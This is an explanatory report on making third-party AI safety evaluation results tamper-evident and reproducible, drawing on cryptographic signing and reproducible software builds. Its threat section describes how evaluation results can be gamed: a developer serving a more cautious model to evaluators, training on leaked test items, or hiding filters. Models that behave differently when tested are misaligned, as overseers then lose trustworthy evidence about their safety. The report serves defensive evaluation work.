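# Making third-party AI safety evaluation results tamper-evident and reproducible

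## How a third-party safety evaluation is run and where its result can be altered

In a third-party AI safety evaluation, an organisation that did not build the AI model (the evaluator) tests it for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually also runs it for customers. Governments, customers and researchers use published results to help judge whether a model is safe enough to use. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

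Readers mostly have to take third-party evaluation results on trust. The developer usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) secret. The model's answers are partly random, so a second run will differ from the first. The developer may replace the model within months, and evaluators often have good reason to keep their questions private. Readers would need less trust if results were tamper-evident and reproducible. A result is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect a later change. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat the work and get the same result, though "the same" needs careful definition. Software engineers have long worked on both problems for programs, and many of the tools used for evaluations come from that work.

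### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, helps with harmful requests. Its staff write 500 harmful requests as test items, such as how to make a certain poison or how to break into a company's network. The harness, the code that runs the test, sends each request once to the developer's endpoint, the network address at which the developer answers requests to a named model. The harness also sends settings with each request, including the model's name, a limit on the length of the answer, any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words.

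The model generates its answer one token at a time, sampling each from a weighted set of possibilities, so it may refuse a request in one run and comply with the same request in another. The harness saves the requests and responses in a transcript. If a test lets the model use tools, such as a command line, the transcript also includes every tool call and its result.

A grader then judges each transcript. The grader can be a person, a program or a second language model with written instructions. Here it marks 12 of the 500 answers as harmful, and the evaluator publishes a report with the resulting score of 2.4%. If the evaluation were repeated honestly, chance alone could change the score by a percentage point or so.

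### Six ways the 2.4% could be false

| What goes wrong | Who could do it | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts edited or invented | The evaluator, or anyone who handles the files before publication | The figure they want, or the cost of a run that never took place |
| Runs left out | The evaluator | A free choice among several genuine results |
| A different model served | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | For the developer, a better score than its real product would earn; for the host, a cheaper model to run |
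| Test leaked beforehand | The developer, from its own logs; a member of the evaluator's staff | A good score on these 500 requests without a safer model |
| Settings misreported | The evaluator; the developer, if it adds filters it does not mention | A result that seems to cover conditions nobody tested |
| Grader changed | The evaluator | A different count from the same answers |

An evaluator may have reasons to shade its result in the developer's favor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a tester who gets a job offer from the company under test halfway through the work and fears that a bad report would lose him both the job and the next invitation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by at least 100 people, evidently addresses similar pressures. It calls for a ban on payment that depends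 on the findings and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. An evaluator tied to a rival developer could have the opposite incentive, since the rival would profit from a bad result. Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's rules require an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly bar a competitor's control.

Transcripts are easy to fabricate, since a language model can write 500 plausible refusals in minutes. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, printed two tables of test scores, asked readers to pick the real one, and then revealed that they had made up both. They also cite a meta-analysis of 18 surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Editing real results is even easier than inventing them. In the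 current release of *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for tests of AI agents, results go into unsigned files that any party in the chain could edit.

An evaluator can alter the result without forging anything, for example by leaving out runs. If it sends the 500 requests three times, gets 12, 17 and 21 harmful answers, and reports only the first run, every transcript is still genuine and every grade correct. The evaluator can also count timeouts as harmless. If 100 of the 500 requests time out and 12 answers are harmful, it would report a rate of 12/500, or 2.4%, although the rate among answered requests is 12/400, or 3%. The protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which concerns audits of AI research agents, therefore keeps every started attempt in the ledger, including timeouts and crashes. This helps only with attempts that enter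 the ledger, and Keita and Homan concede that their own scheme likewise cannot count runs made outside it.

Whoever serves the model can substitute a different one, since the evaluator sees only an address and a model name. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern deployed AI models, lists lying about the model's identity among the attacks open to whoever serves it. A developer could recognise the evaluator's account and route requests from it to a more cautious version. It could also keep the same weights and put an extra filter in front of them.

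The leak is harder to avoid, because a test through an endpoint delivers the questions to the developer's computers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the result to that of a student who saw the exam questions beforehand. They say that either the evaluator always had to give up its questions, protected by contracts and no-logging promises, or the developer had to give up its weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) treats both deliberate and incidental training on test prompts as dangers. A model that has learned to refuse these 500 requests could score close to zero and still answer a paraphrase of each. For this reason, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators withhold a large share of their test sets, although outsiders then cannot inspect the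 withheld questions.

Settings can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance rose by up to 59%. In the invented case, the crucial setting is "one answer each". If every request had the same 2.4% chance of a harmful answer on each try, the same model would give at least one harmful answer to about 22% of requests when allowed ten tries at each.

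Grading rules matter as much. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that relied on shortcuts. METR disclosed that correction, but an evaluator could shift a result just as far by secretly changing the grading rule after seeing the answers. If 30 of the 500 answers open with a refusal and then give partial help, a stricter grader that counts them as harmful finds 42 harmful answers instead of 12, which raises the rate from 2.4% to 8.4%. ISED wants evaluators to publish the grading model's version and prompt, and to disclose how far humans checked its grades.

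### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

Four tools from cryptography recur in nearly every proposal to make such results checkable.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reader who has the hash of the 500 transcripts can tell whether the files on the evaluator's website are the originals. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of security scanners for AI models, comes with checksums for its test files and all 510 execution records. Someone who edits a file can also compute and post a new hash, so the original hash must be kept somewhere the editor does not control.

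A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret value that will be revealed later. Suppose the evaluator counts 12 harmful answers and wants to fix that number before the developer comments on the draft. It publishes the hash of the number combined with a salt, a long random string. Without the salt, anyone could find the number by hashing every value from 0 to 500 and seeing which one matches. When the evaluator later reveals the number and the salt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the number hasn't changed. The evaluator can use the same method to fix the 500 requests before the run without showing them to anyone.

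A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to sign the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the evaluator publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a record whose hash is 5, it computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. A reader cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 5, which matches the record's hash. If someone alters the record so that its hash becomes 6, the signature still yields 5 and the check fails. Forging a new signature requires the secret 7, which anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can factor in a useful time.

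Keita and Homan express this guarantee as a formula. An independent observer witnesses a run, writes a record R and signs its hash. The probability that a different record passes the check is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two files with the same hash, and both are practically zero. The guarantee depends on who holds the signing key. An evaluator that signs its own record can sign an invented one just as easily, so its signature proves only that the evaluator vouches for that record.

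A Merkle tree lets someone check one transcript without seeing the rest. With four transcripts, the evaluator hashes each to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together into h12, and h3 and h4 into h34, then hashes h12 and h34 into a single root, which it signs. To show a regulator that transcript 3 belongs to the record, the evaluator provides the transcript, h4 and h12. The regulator hashes the transcript to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get the root, and compares it with the signed root. For 500 transcripts, the proof needs at most nine extra hashes. This method suits tests whose items are dangerous to publish, but each transcript needs its own salt because many refusals are short and stereotyped, and an outsider could otherwise guess one and confirm it from its hash.

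### Detecting a change and repeating the work

None of these tools prevents tampering. The evaluator can still change a 12 to an 11 in the file, or delete the file, but a reader with the signed root can detect this if they check. The tools also reveal only changes made after hashing, so an evaluator can still hash and sign invented transcripts, or real ones from the wrong model.

Some of the remaining doubts call for repeating the work, which can mean at least three things. Recomputing the score means counting again from the saved transcripts and grades. The result should be exactly 12 out of 500, and a reader who also has the grading instructions can check whether the grades follow from them. Rerunning the test means sending the same 500 requests to the same model, which must still exist. An honest rerun might find 9 harmful answers or 15, so it can expose a wholly invented result but not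 a small edit. Replicating the finding means writing 500 new requests of the same kind. Only replication can show that a low score came from a leaked test, because a model trained on the old requests loses that advantage on new ones.

Even the first of these is often impossible in ordinary research. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Of those papers, 40% came with code or data, and 44% of those packages ran, so about 18% of the papers had a working package. Running the code today shows that it can produce results of that sort, but doesn't show that it produced the published ones.

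### Practice at the end of 2026

In autumn 2026, developers promised outside evaluators greater access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access would not be comparable to an employee's.

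Better access helps the evaluator learn more but does little for a reader who doubts the evaluator, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for how evaluators inside a company should report what they find.

Ansari's September 2026 survey found that none of three large evaluation services that evaluators can rent cryptographically signs its results, based on their documentation as of 22 May. The services are Amazon's Bedrock Model Evaluation, OpenAI's Evals (which OpenAI had already scheduled to close on 30 November) and the evaluation service in Google's Vertex AI. Ansari rates ordinary reporting of results as deployable now and cryptographically checkable results as a research problem, which on the survey's scale means roughly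 five to ten years away.

Ansari's rating is too pessimistic for signing alone. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a commercial tool for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) that already produces a signed bundle for every run. The bundle holds the outcome of each attempt, the versions of the dataset and grading rubrics, the model's name and the hash of the final report. But the customer signs it with the same key it uses for its software releases, so a company that tests its own product also vouches for the test. Keita and Homan insist that an independent party hold the key, and their system, K-Veritas, is already in use for research experiments. Ansari's rating fits the harder task of tying a signed score to answers that the named model really gave.

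## Reproducible builds and signed provenance in software

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone can read the source of a free program, but most users install a binary that somebody else compiled, and they can't tell by looking at it whether it came from the published source. Levsen (2026) adds in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* that even the people who compile the binaries don't really know. An attacker who adds a few lines of malicious code during compilation can reach every user without changing the public source.

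Someone who reads an evaluation report has a published method and a published score but no way to check whether the method produced the score. Software engineers have developed two remedies for a similar problem, which is that users can't tell whether a published binary was compiled from the published source code. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the source again and compare the result with the published binary. Signed provenance is a statement of how a file was made, signed by whoever made it.

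### A reproducible build, step by step

Under the definition in Levsen's talk, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-identical copies of the result. If a free text editor's build is reproducible, for example, a volunteer can check version 2.1 by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the published copy.

The editor's programmers first have to pin its inputs. If the build file specifies the latest version of a spell-checking library, the build could use one file on Monday and a different one on Friday, so they replace "latest" with an exact version number or a hash. *Reproducible Builds*, a page in the handbook of the software company GitLab, sets this rule for every input to a build.

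The volunteer also needs the original build environment, because two versions of a compiler often translate the same source into different bytes. Debian, a free operating system, records the exact versions of the compiler and other tools in a .buildinfo file for each build.

Even then the two binaries may differ for trivial reasons. Levsen lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by build paths. If the editor contains the line "compiled on 9 May at 14:02", a later build will contain a different time, so programmers substitute a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source. A folder name like /home/anna/editor can also end up inside the binary, so they remove it or always build in the same folder. Some computers list a folder's files in no fixed order, so a packaging tool has to sort them before combining them.

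The volunteer can now compile the editor and compare the hash of the result with that of the published binary. For Debian, a program called rebuilderd automates this. It reads the .buildinfo file, recreates the listed environment, compiles the package in isolation and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates these efforts, wants several third parties to do this for each program, so they can reach a consensus on whether somebody compromised the build.

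A single matching rebuild shows that a binary came from its claimed source, but another person's rebuild may not match. In *Verified vs. Verifiable Reproducible Builds*, Wheeler (2025) quotes an example from Vagrant Cascadian in which a build that puts two items in random order appears reproducible about half the time. Five rebuilds of such a program would all match the original binary by chance only about once in 32 tries.

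The rebuilders must also be independent of one another, according to the *Frequently asked questions* of SLSA, a widely used set of security requirements for builds. If all the rebuilders run the same software and it has a flaw that a build request can trigger, one attacker can compromise them all. This concern applies to Debian's checks, for which Levsen counts five or six installations that rebuild packages, all running rebuilderd.

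### How often rebuilding works

Levsen reported in May 2026 that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, Debian's next release, rebuilt identically, with 512 source packages still failing. In the security updates for trixie, the release before forky, the figure was 82.7%, although only 15 source packages failed. The project also runs a harsher test that deliberately varies the build conditions. Forky's pass rate on the same kind of PC is 95.4%, according to a Reproducible Builds status page.

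Reaching these rates took twelve years and 4,347 bug fixes, and Debian now enforces them. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the software that admits packages to the next release would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers soon added in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026) that there would be exceptions. Older packages that have never rebuilt identically still get through for now.

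Results are far worse where nobody has done this work. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Only 15.4% of rebuilds from one automated tool and 19.1% from another matched the published file exactly. Under rules the researchers wrote to ignore harmless differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source counted as the same. The looser standard accepts many honest builds that exact matching would reject, but users then have to trust the rules as well as the hashes.

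Builds can also become harder to reproduce over time. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka, Zacchiroli and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps, the oldest from 2018, that had all rebuilt identically when they were released. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Missing dependencies (other people's code that an app needs) caused 76% of the failed builds. An exact list of inputs is of little use when one of them is no longer available, which is a risk for AI evaluations because developers routinely retire old models.

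### Signed provenance

Rebuilding takes time and requires the source. Provenance gives users something they can check in seconds, before a rebuild or instead of one.

in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of software production, supplies a common format. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject and a predicate. The subject is the file in question, identified by its hash. The predicate is the claim about that file, with a label for the type of claim. For the text editor, the subject would be the hash of the version 2.1 binary, and the predicate would give the source version, the build service and the build instructions. An outer layer, which in-toto calls the envelope, carries the signature. Software that checks the statement matches the subject by hash alone, so a user can rename the file freely, but after a one-byte change the statement no longer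 applies to it.

The value of a provenance statement depends on who produced it, and SLSA's *Build* requirements grade provenance from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 means no provenance. At level 1 provenance exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, so it mainly catches honest mistakes. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, which reveals any later change to the binary. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the programmer's build steps, so a forger would have to break into the service. Each level covers only one build, so a level 3 program may contain a level 0 library.

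On this scale, a record that evaluators sign themselves offers little more than level 1. The equivalent of level 2 would need a testing service, run by someone other than the evaluator, to sign a record of what its harness sent and received.

A signing key that stays in use for years can leak, and its owner then has to warn everyone who relies on it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to its *Overview*, the signer's software creates a new pair of keys, and the signer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The software signs the file, discards the private key, and enters the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public list that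 can only be added to.

A user's software later checks the signature, confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate, compares the account name with the expected one and looks for proof of the log entry. The entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Sigstore's *Security model* states that someone who takes over an account may obtain certificates in its name, and that misbehaviour by the service might go unnoticed if no outsider watches the logs. The user must also know which account to expect, because a valid signature can come from an address that only resembles the evaluator's.

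### Signing model weights

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted these tools to AI models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of every file's hash, with one signature over the whole list. Verification fails if someone replaces the tokenizer, even if the weights are unchanged.

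NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Signing can also start before publication, during training. The scheme in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the training job its own short-lived certificate, and the public log helps a company notice an insider who releases a model in its name. But fewer people check signatures than make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how model files reach the servers that run them, found that verification on download is still a manual step.

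A signed statement can also carry a test result. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes claims that a file is intact, claims about how it was made, and claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. If a claim proves false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust the signer less in future. CoSAI also warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

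A reader can't run this check on a closed model, because it requires hashing the files, and a customer who sends requests to an endpoint has no copy of them. Sharif writes in a draft standard that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

Open weights don't remove the difficulty entirely, because many people run a compressed copy, called a quantized model. It stores each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16, and usually comes from someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature covers only the original. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but a signature on a sabotaged copy would be just as valid. To confirm that the copy was made from the original, someone has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

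In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to repeat the build, and the file format has no field for this information.

One missing detail was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 0 for 1.15 × 1.15 − 1.32 if it first rounds the product from 1.3225 to 1.32, but 0.0025 if it rounds only at the end. Such differences can change the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai supplied this setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Most of the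 files were therefore already reproducible, but their makers hadn't recorded all the details needed to reproduce them.

### SolarWinds and xz

The SolarWinds attack shows that a valid signature does not prove that software was built from the source code its programmers reviewed. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages computer networks. The attackers' code replaced a source file with a malicious one while Orion was compiling, then restored the original, so programmers who read the stored source saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the resulting update with its genuine certificate, so it passed every signature check, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

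An independent rebuild from the clean source would have produced a different binary. Wheeler used the attack in *Add verified reproducible builds, maybe as SLSA 5* to criticise an early version of SLSA, which he thought assumed that some build systems can't be subverted. A subverted build system can produce false provenance as well as a tampered binary.

But Orion was closed software, so no outsider had the source to rebuild it from. According to SLSA's FAQ, the owner of closed source code must either show it to several independent rebuilders, which many owners refuse to do, or set up several independent rebuilding systems in-house, which is probably too expensive. Developers of closed AI models face almost the same choice.

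Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and became a trusted maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on affected systems through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

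The signatures on those releases were authentic because the attacker was the maintainer. The attacker had hidden the main payload among test files in the public source repository, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release archive, the source bundle that many Linux distributions compile. Rebuilding from the archive would therefore have reproduced the published binary exactly, including the backdoor, while anyone who rebuilt from the repository would have got a harmless program and might have investigated why it differed.

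Comparing every release with its repository is laborious because one must first find the matching version. According to Reproducible Builds' summary of a study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the usual method of matching by version label failed for 15% of 2,984 Python packages. An attacker with a maintainer's powers could also have put the script in the repository, and rebuilding would then have revealed nothing. More generally, Levsen says that insecure software is still insecure even if it builds reproducibly.

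Likewise, if the evaluator's 500 requests in a safety test are too easy, the score will be misleading even if the run is recorded perfectly.

### A compromised compiler

Rebuilders can also agree on a bad binary if they all use the same bad tool. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described the extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His altered compiler inserted a secret password when it compiled the login program, and inserted the code for both changes when it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the existing compiler still got the backdoor, and all their hashes matched.

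Wheeler described his reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose a programmer suspects compiler A, whose source is public and which was used to compile itself. She compiles A's source with an unrelated compiler, B, to produce A1. A1's bytes differ from A's because B translates the source differently, but A1 should behave exactly as the source specifies. She then compiles A's source with A1 to produce A2. A2 will match A bit for bit unless A contains Thompson's trick, in which case A2 will lack the hidden code.

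B can have other flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The method requires A to be deterministic, so that the same source always yields the same bytes.

### From a build to an evaluation

Programmers can make a build deterministic, using inputs that other people can obtain. Anyone with the same source, compiler and environment then gets an identical binary, so a mismatch means there was an attack or an oversight.

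An evaluation's transcripts depend on the requests, the model's weights, the settings and many random choices. An outsider testing a closed model doesn't have the weights, can't fix all the random choices, and sees only the settings the developer discloses. A mismatch between two runs is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

The harness, however, is ordinary software that an evaluator can pin, build and sign, though rebuilding it may not produce an identical copy. Evaluators often run agent tests inside Docker containers, which are packaged environments built from a recipe. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) tested about 1,100 such recipes from public repositories. Only 2.7% gave bit-identical results as written, and 78.7% still produced different content under a stricter build process, even when differences in metadata were ignored. Saving the finished container and publishing its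 hash is safer than publishing only the recipe.

| In a software build | In an evaluation | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The test requests, harness code and grading instructions | The evaluator may need to keep the requests secret, so outsiders can't inspect them all |
| Compiler | The model, which turns requests into answers, and the grader, which turns answers into scores | Anyone can run a free compiler and get the same output; only the developer and its chosen hosts can run a closed model, and its answers vary at random |
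| Build environment | The settings, system prompt, filters, tools and serving software | The developer controls part of this and can change it without notice |
| Binary | The transcripts and the score | A second run gives new transcripts and often a slightly different score |
| Independent rebuilder | A second evaluator who repeats the test | Both evaluators send requests to the same developer, which could deceive both in the same way |

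## What to hash, store and sign in an evaluation record

A useful signature covers the whole evaluation record, which consists of the score and the inputs, settings, transcripts and grades behind it. If an evaluator signed only a statement that 12 of 500 answers were harmful, readers could detect later changes to the score but would have nothing to check it against.

Leaving out one detail can make a score impossible to interpret. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test, from testers who used different harnesses.

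### The fields of the record

| Field | What the evaluator stores | Exact, or only described? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The text of each request and a salted hash of it | Exact |
| Harness | The commit (the identifier that the version-tracking program Git gives to a saved version of the code) and a note of any unsaved changes | Exact if there are no unsaved changes |
| Container image | The finished image and its hash | Exact |
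| Tools | The version of every program and library, and whatever each tool returned | Exact for the evaluator's own software; a live website may change, so only the returned pages are exact |
| System prompt | The full text | Exact for the evaluator's prompt; the developer may add another that the evaluator never sees |
| Model identifier | The name in the request, the name in the response, the address and the time | The names are exact, but only the developer knows what they refer to |
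| Sampling settings | Temperature and every other setting, including defaults | Exact as sent; the endpoint may ignore or change them |
| Limits | Tokens, time and attempts per request | Exact, but a time limit allows less work when the endpoint is slow |
| Retries and errors | Every failed attempt, with its error message | Exact |
| Transcripts | The raw requests and responses, with all tool calls and their results | Exact |
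| Grader | A program's code; a model's name, prompt, settings and replies; or people's instructions and individual grades | Exact for a program; for models and people, only the grades they gave |
| Exclusions | Each dropped item, with the reason and the time | Exact, though the reason is a matter of judgment |
| Result | The count, the total and the formula | Exact |

Inspect, a free harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already records most of this. UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields, and several help readers catch a specific mistake or trick. The Git commit comes with a "dirty" flag for uncommitted changes, because a commit doesn't identify the code that ran if someone edited it just before the run. An operator can also change a limit during a run, so Inspect logs each change with its author and time.

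When an item is rerun, the record has to include the original transcript as well as the new one. An operator can mark items in an Inspect log as invalid, and Inspect then reruns them automatically as part of a set of evaluations. An evaluator could misuse this to rerun only the 12 harmful answers, some of which would probably turn into refusals.

The list of library versions may not match what the computer actually loaded. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, checked this by logging every code module its software loaded. It traced each of the 69 modules to a file.

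Evaluators should hash the test items themselves, since the procedure for selecting them may pick different items later. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 public tests on three models and compared their results with the official ones. For one test, the two runs had no items in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same procedure picked different examples. On another test, one model's official score was zero because its stored answers were empty, whereas the rerun produced real answers. Without the stored answers, a reader would have assumed that the model had answered every item incorrectly.

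The model name in the response is often more precise than the one in the request. For example, when Batzner and colleagues convert Inspect logs to their own format, they may replace the requested name, "gpt-4o-mini", with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", the dated version that the endpoint returned. Inspect also lists any items that a fallback model answered. These names don't prove that the named model answered.

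For the hidden parts of an endpoint, such as filters and the developer's own system prompt, the evaluator can only record what the developer discloses and when.

### A signed statement for the 500 requests

The in-toto format suits this record well. Its subject can be a manifest, which is a file that lists the hash of every other file in the record, including the published report. Its predicate can give the main facts about the run. This example uses an invented predicate type and invented values, with shortened hashes:

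```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "record-manifest.json", "digest": {"sha256": "9f3c..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "safety-evaluation v1",
  "predicate": {
    "testItems": {"count": 500, "merkleRoot": "41d0..."},
    "harness": {"commit": "7be2...", "unsavedChanges": false},
    "containerImage": {"sha256": "c85a..."},
    "systemPrompt": {"sha256": "06f1..."},
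    "model": {"requested": "model-x", "returned": "model-x-2026-10-02"},
    "settings": {"temperature": 1.0, "maxTokens": 4000, "attemptsPerItem": 1},
    "errorsRetried": 7,
    "exclusions": 0,
    "transcripts": {"count": 500, "merkleRoot": "b2e7..."},
    "grader": {
      "model": "grader-y-2026-08-15",
      "promptSha256": "5d90...",
      "repliesMerkleRoot": "e33b..."
    },
    "result": {"harmful": 12, "total": 500}
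  }
}
```

(In a real statement, the two type fields contain web addresses.) The evaluator can publish all of this without revealing any of the 500 requests.

Everyone who checks the record has to hash the same bytes. Inspect can store a log as a compressed file or as plain text, and converting one to the other changes the hash but not the content. Two programs can also write the same data with different spacing or in a different order. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed protocol for signed records of what AI systems decide and do, avoids these differences by using RFC 8785, a standard that allows only one way to write a given set of data.

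AIREP also rejects any file in which the same name appears twice. If a file contained both "harmful": 12 and "harmful": 42, one program might read the first number and another the second, even though both had checked the same hash. Ambiguity also caused trouble in practice when an outside programmer wrote software for an early version of AIREP. The rules on which bytes to sign could plausibly be read in more than one way, and signatures made under the wrong readings failed the official check.

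### Disclosing one transcript

The evaluator hashes each transcript together with a random salt and arranges the 500 hashes in a Merkle tree. Twelve blank entries bring the total to 512, and nine rounds of hashing in pairs reduce these to a single root, which the evaluator includes in the signed statement.

Suppose a regulator asks to see transcript 137. The evaluator sends the transcript, its salt and nine hashes. The first is the hash of transcript 138, and the other eight are the combined hashes of transcripts 139–140, 141–144, 129–136, 145–160, 161–192, 193–256, 1–128 and 257–500 (the last group also includes the blanks). The regulator hashes transcript 137 with its salt and combines the result with each of the nine in turn, putting 129–136 and 1–128 on the left because they come earlier. If the final hash matches the signed root, transcript 137 belongs to the record. The nine hashes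 take up 288 bytes and reveal none of the other 499 transcripts.

Without salts, the regulator could use the hash of transcript 138 to test guesses at its wording, a weakness that Abak notes in any hash of guessable content. A graphics card can try billions of guesses per second, but a random 32-byte salt makes the search infeasible. But if all 500 transcripts shared one salt, the evaluator would reveal it along with transcript 137, and the regulator could again test guesses at the other 499.

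Hashes of the requests alone are even easier to reverse by guessing. Every Eval Ever, the common format for test results that Batzner and colleagues propose, includes an optional unsalted hash of each item's question and reference answer. This lets researchers recognise the same item in results from different sources. But if an evaluator published these hashes for a private test, a developer could check whether a particular question was on it. Evaluators with private tests need salted hashes, which can't be matched across sources in this way.

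The person checking the record should choose which transcripts to see, since an evaluator could otherwise disclose only the ones that support its result. Suppose an evaluator graded 500 transcripts and wrongly marked 30 harmful answers as harmless. A random sample of 50 transcripts would include at least one of those 30 errors about 96% of the time, and the other 450 transcripts would stay private.

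### Recomputing the score

Anyone with the stored transcripts and a deterministic grader can recompute the score exactly, even after the developer retires the model. A deterministic grader always gives the same grade to the same answer. In a test of hacking ability, for example, it can be a program that searches the model's answer for a secret string planted on the target computer. The reader rebuilds the Merkle root from the transcripts, runs the grader on each one, applies the listed exclusions and compares the total with the published result.

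The reader also needs the formula used to calculate each score. Batzner and colleagues give two values of a standard measure of prediction error for the same model, 5.47 and 8.79. The underlying measurements were identical, but one program averaged over tokens and the other over words.

Recomputing a score can mean running the evaluator's code, which is risky for a reader who doesn't trust the evaluator. Inspect can recalculate totals from the stored grades, but if the formula is in the evaluator's own file, the reader must let Inspect run that file. UK AISI advises doing so only for trusted logs. According to UK AISI's changelog, Inspect used to import files named in a log automatically when it recomputed a result. Sceptical readers should read the evaluator's code first and run it in a container without access to their other files.

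When a language model does the grading, the evaluator depends on a second endpoint that can change without notice. The record should contain the grader's name, prompt and settings, and its full reply for each of the 500 answers. A reader can then judge whether the stored grades are reasonable and confirm that they add up to 12, even though running the grader again might give 11 or 14. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* proposes that test files should also include how often a model grader agreed with human experts, on which examples and when. It also proposes that the software should reject a grader without this information.

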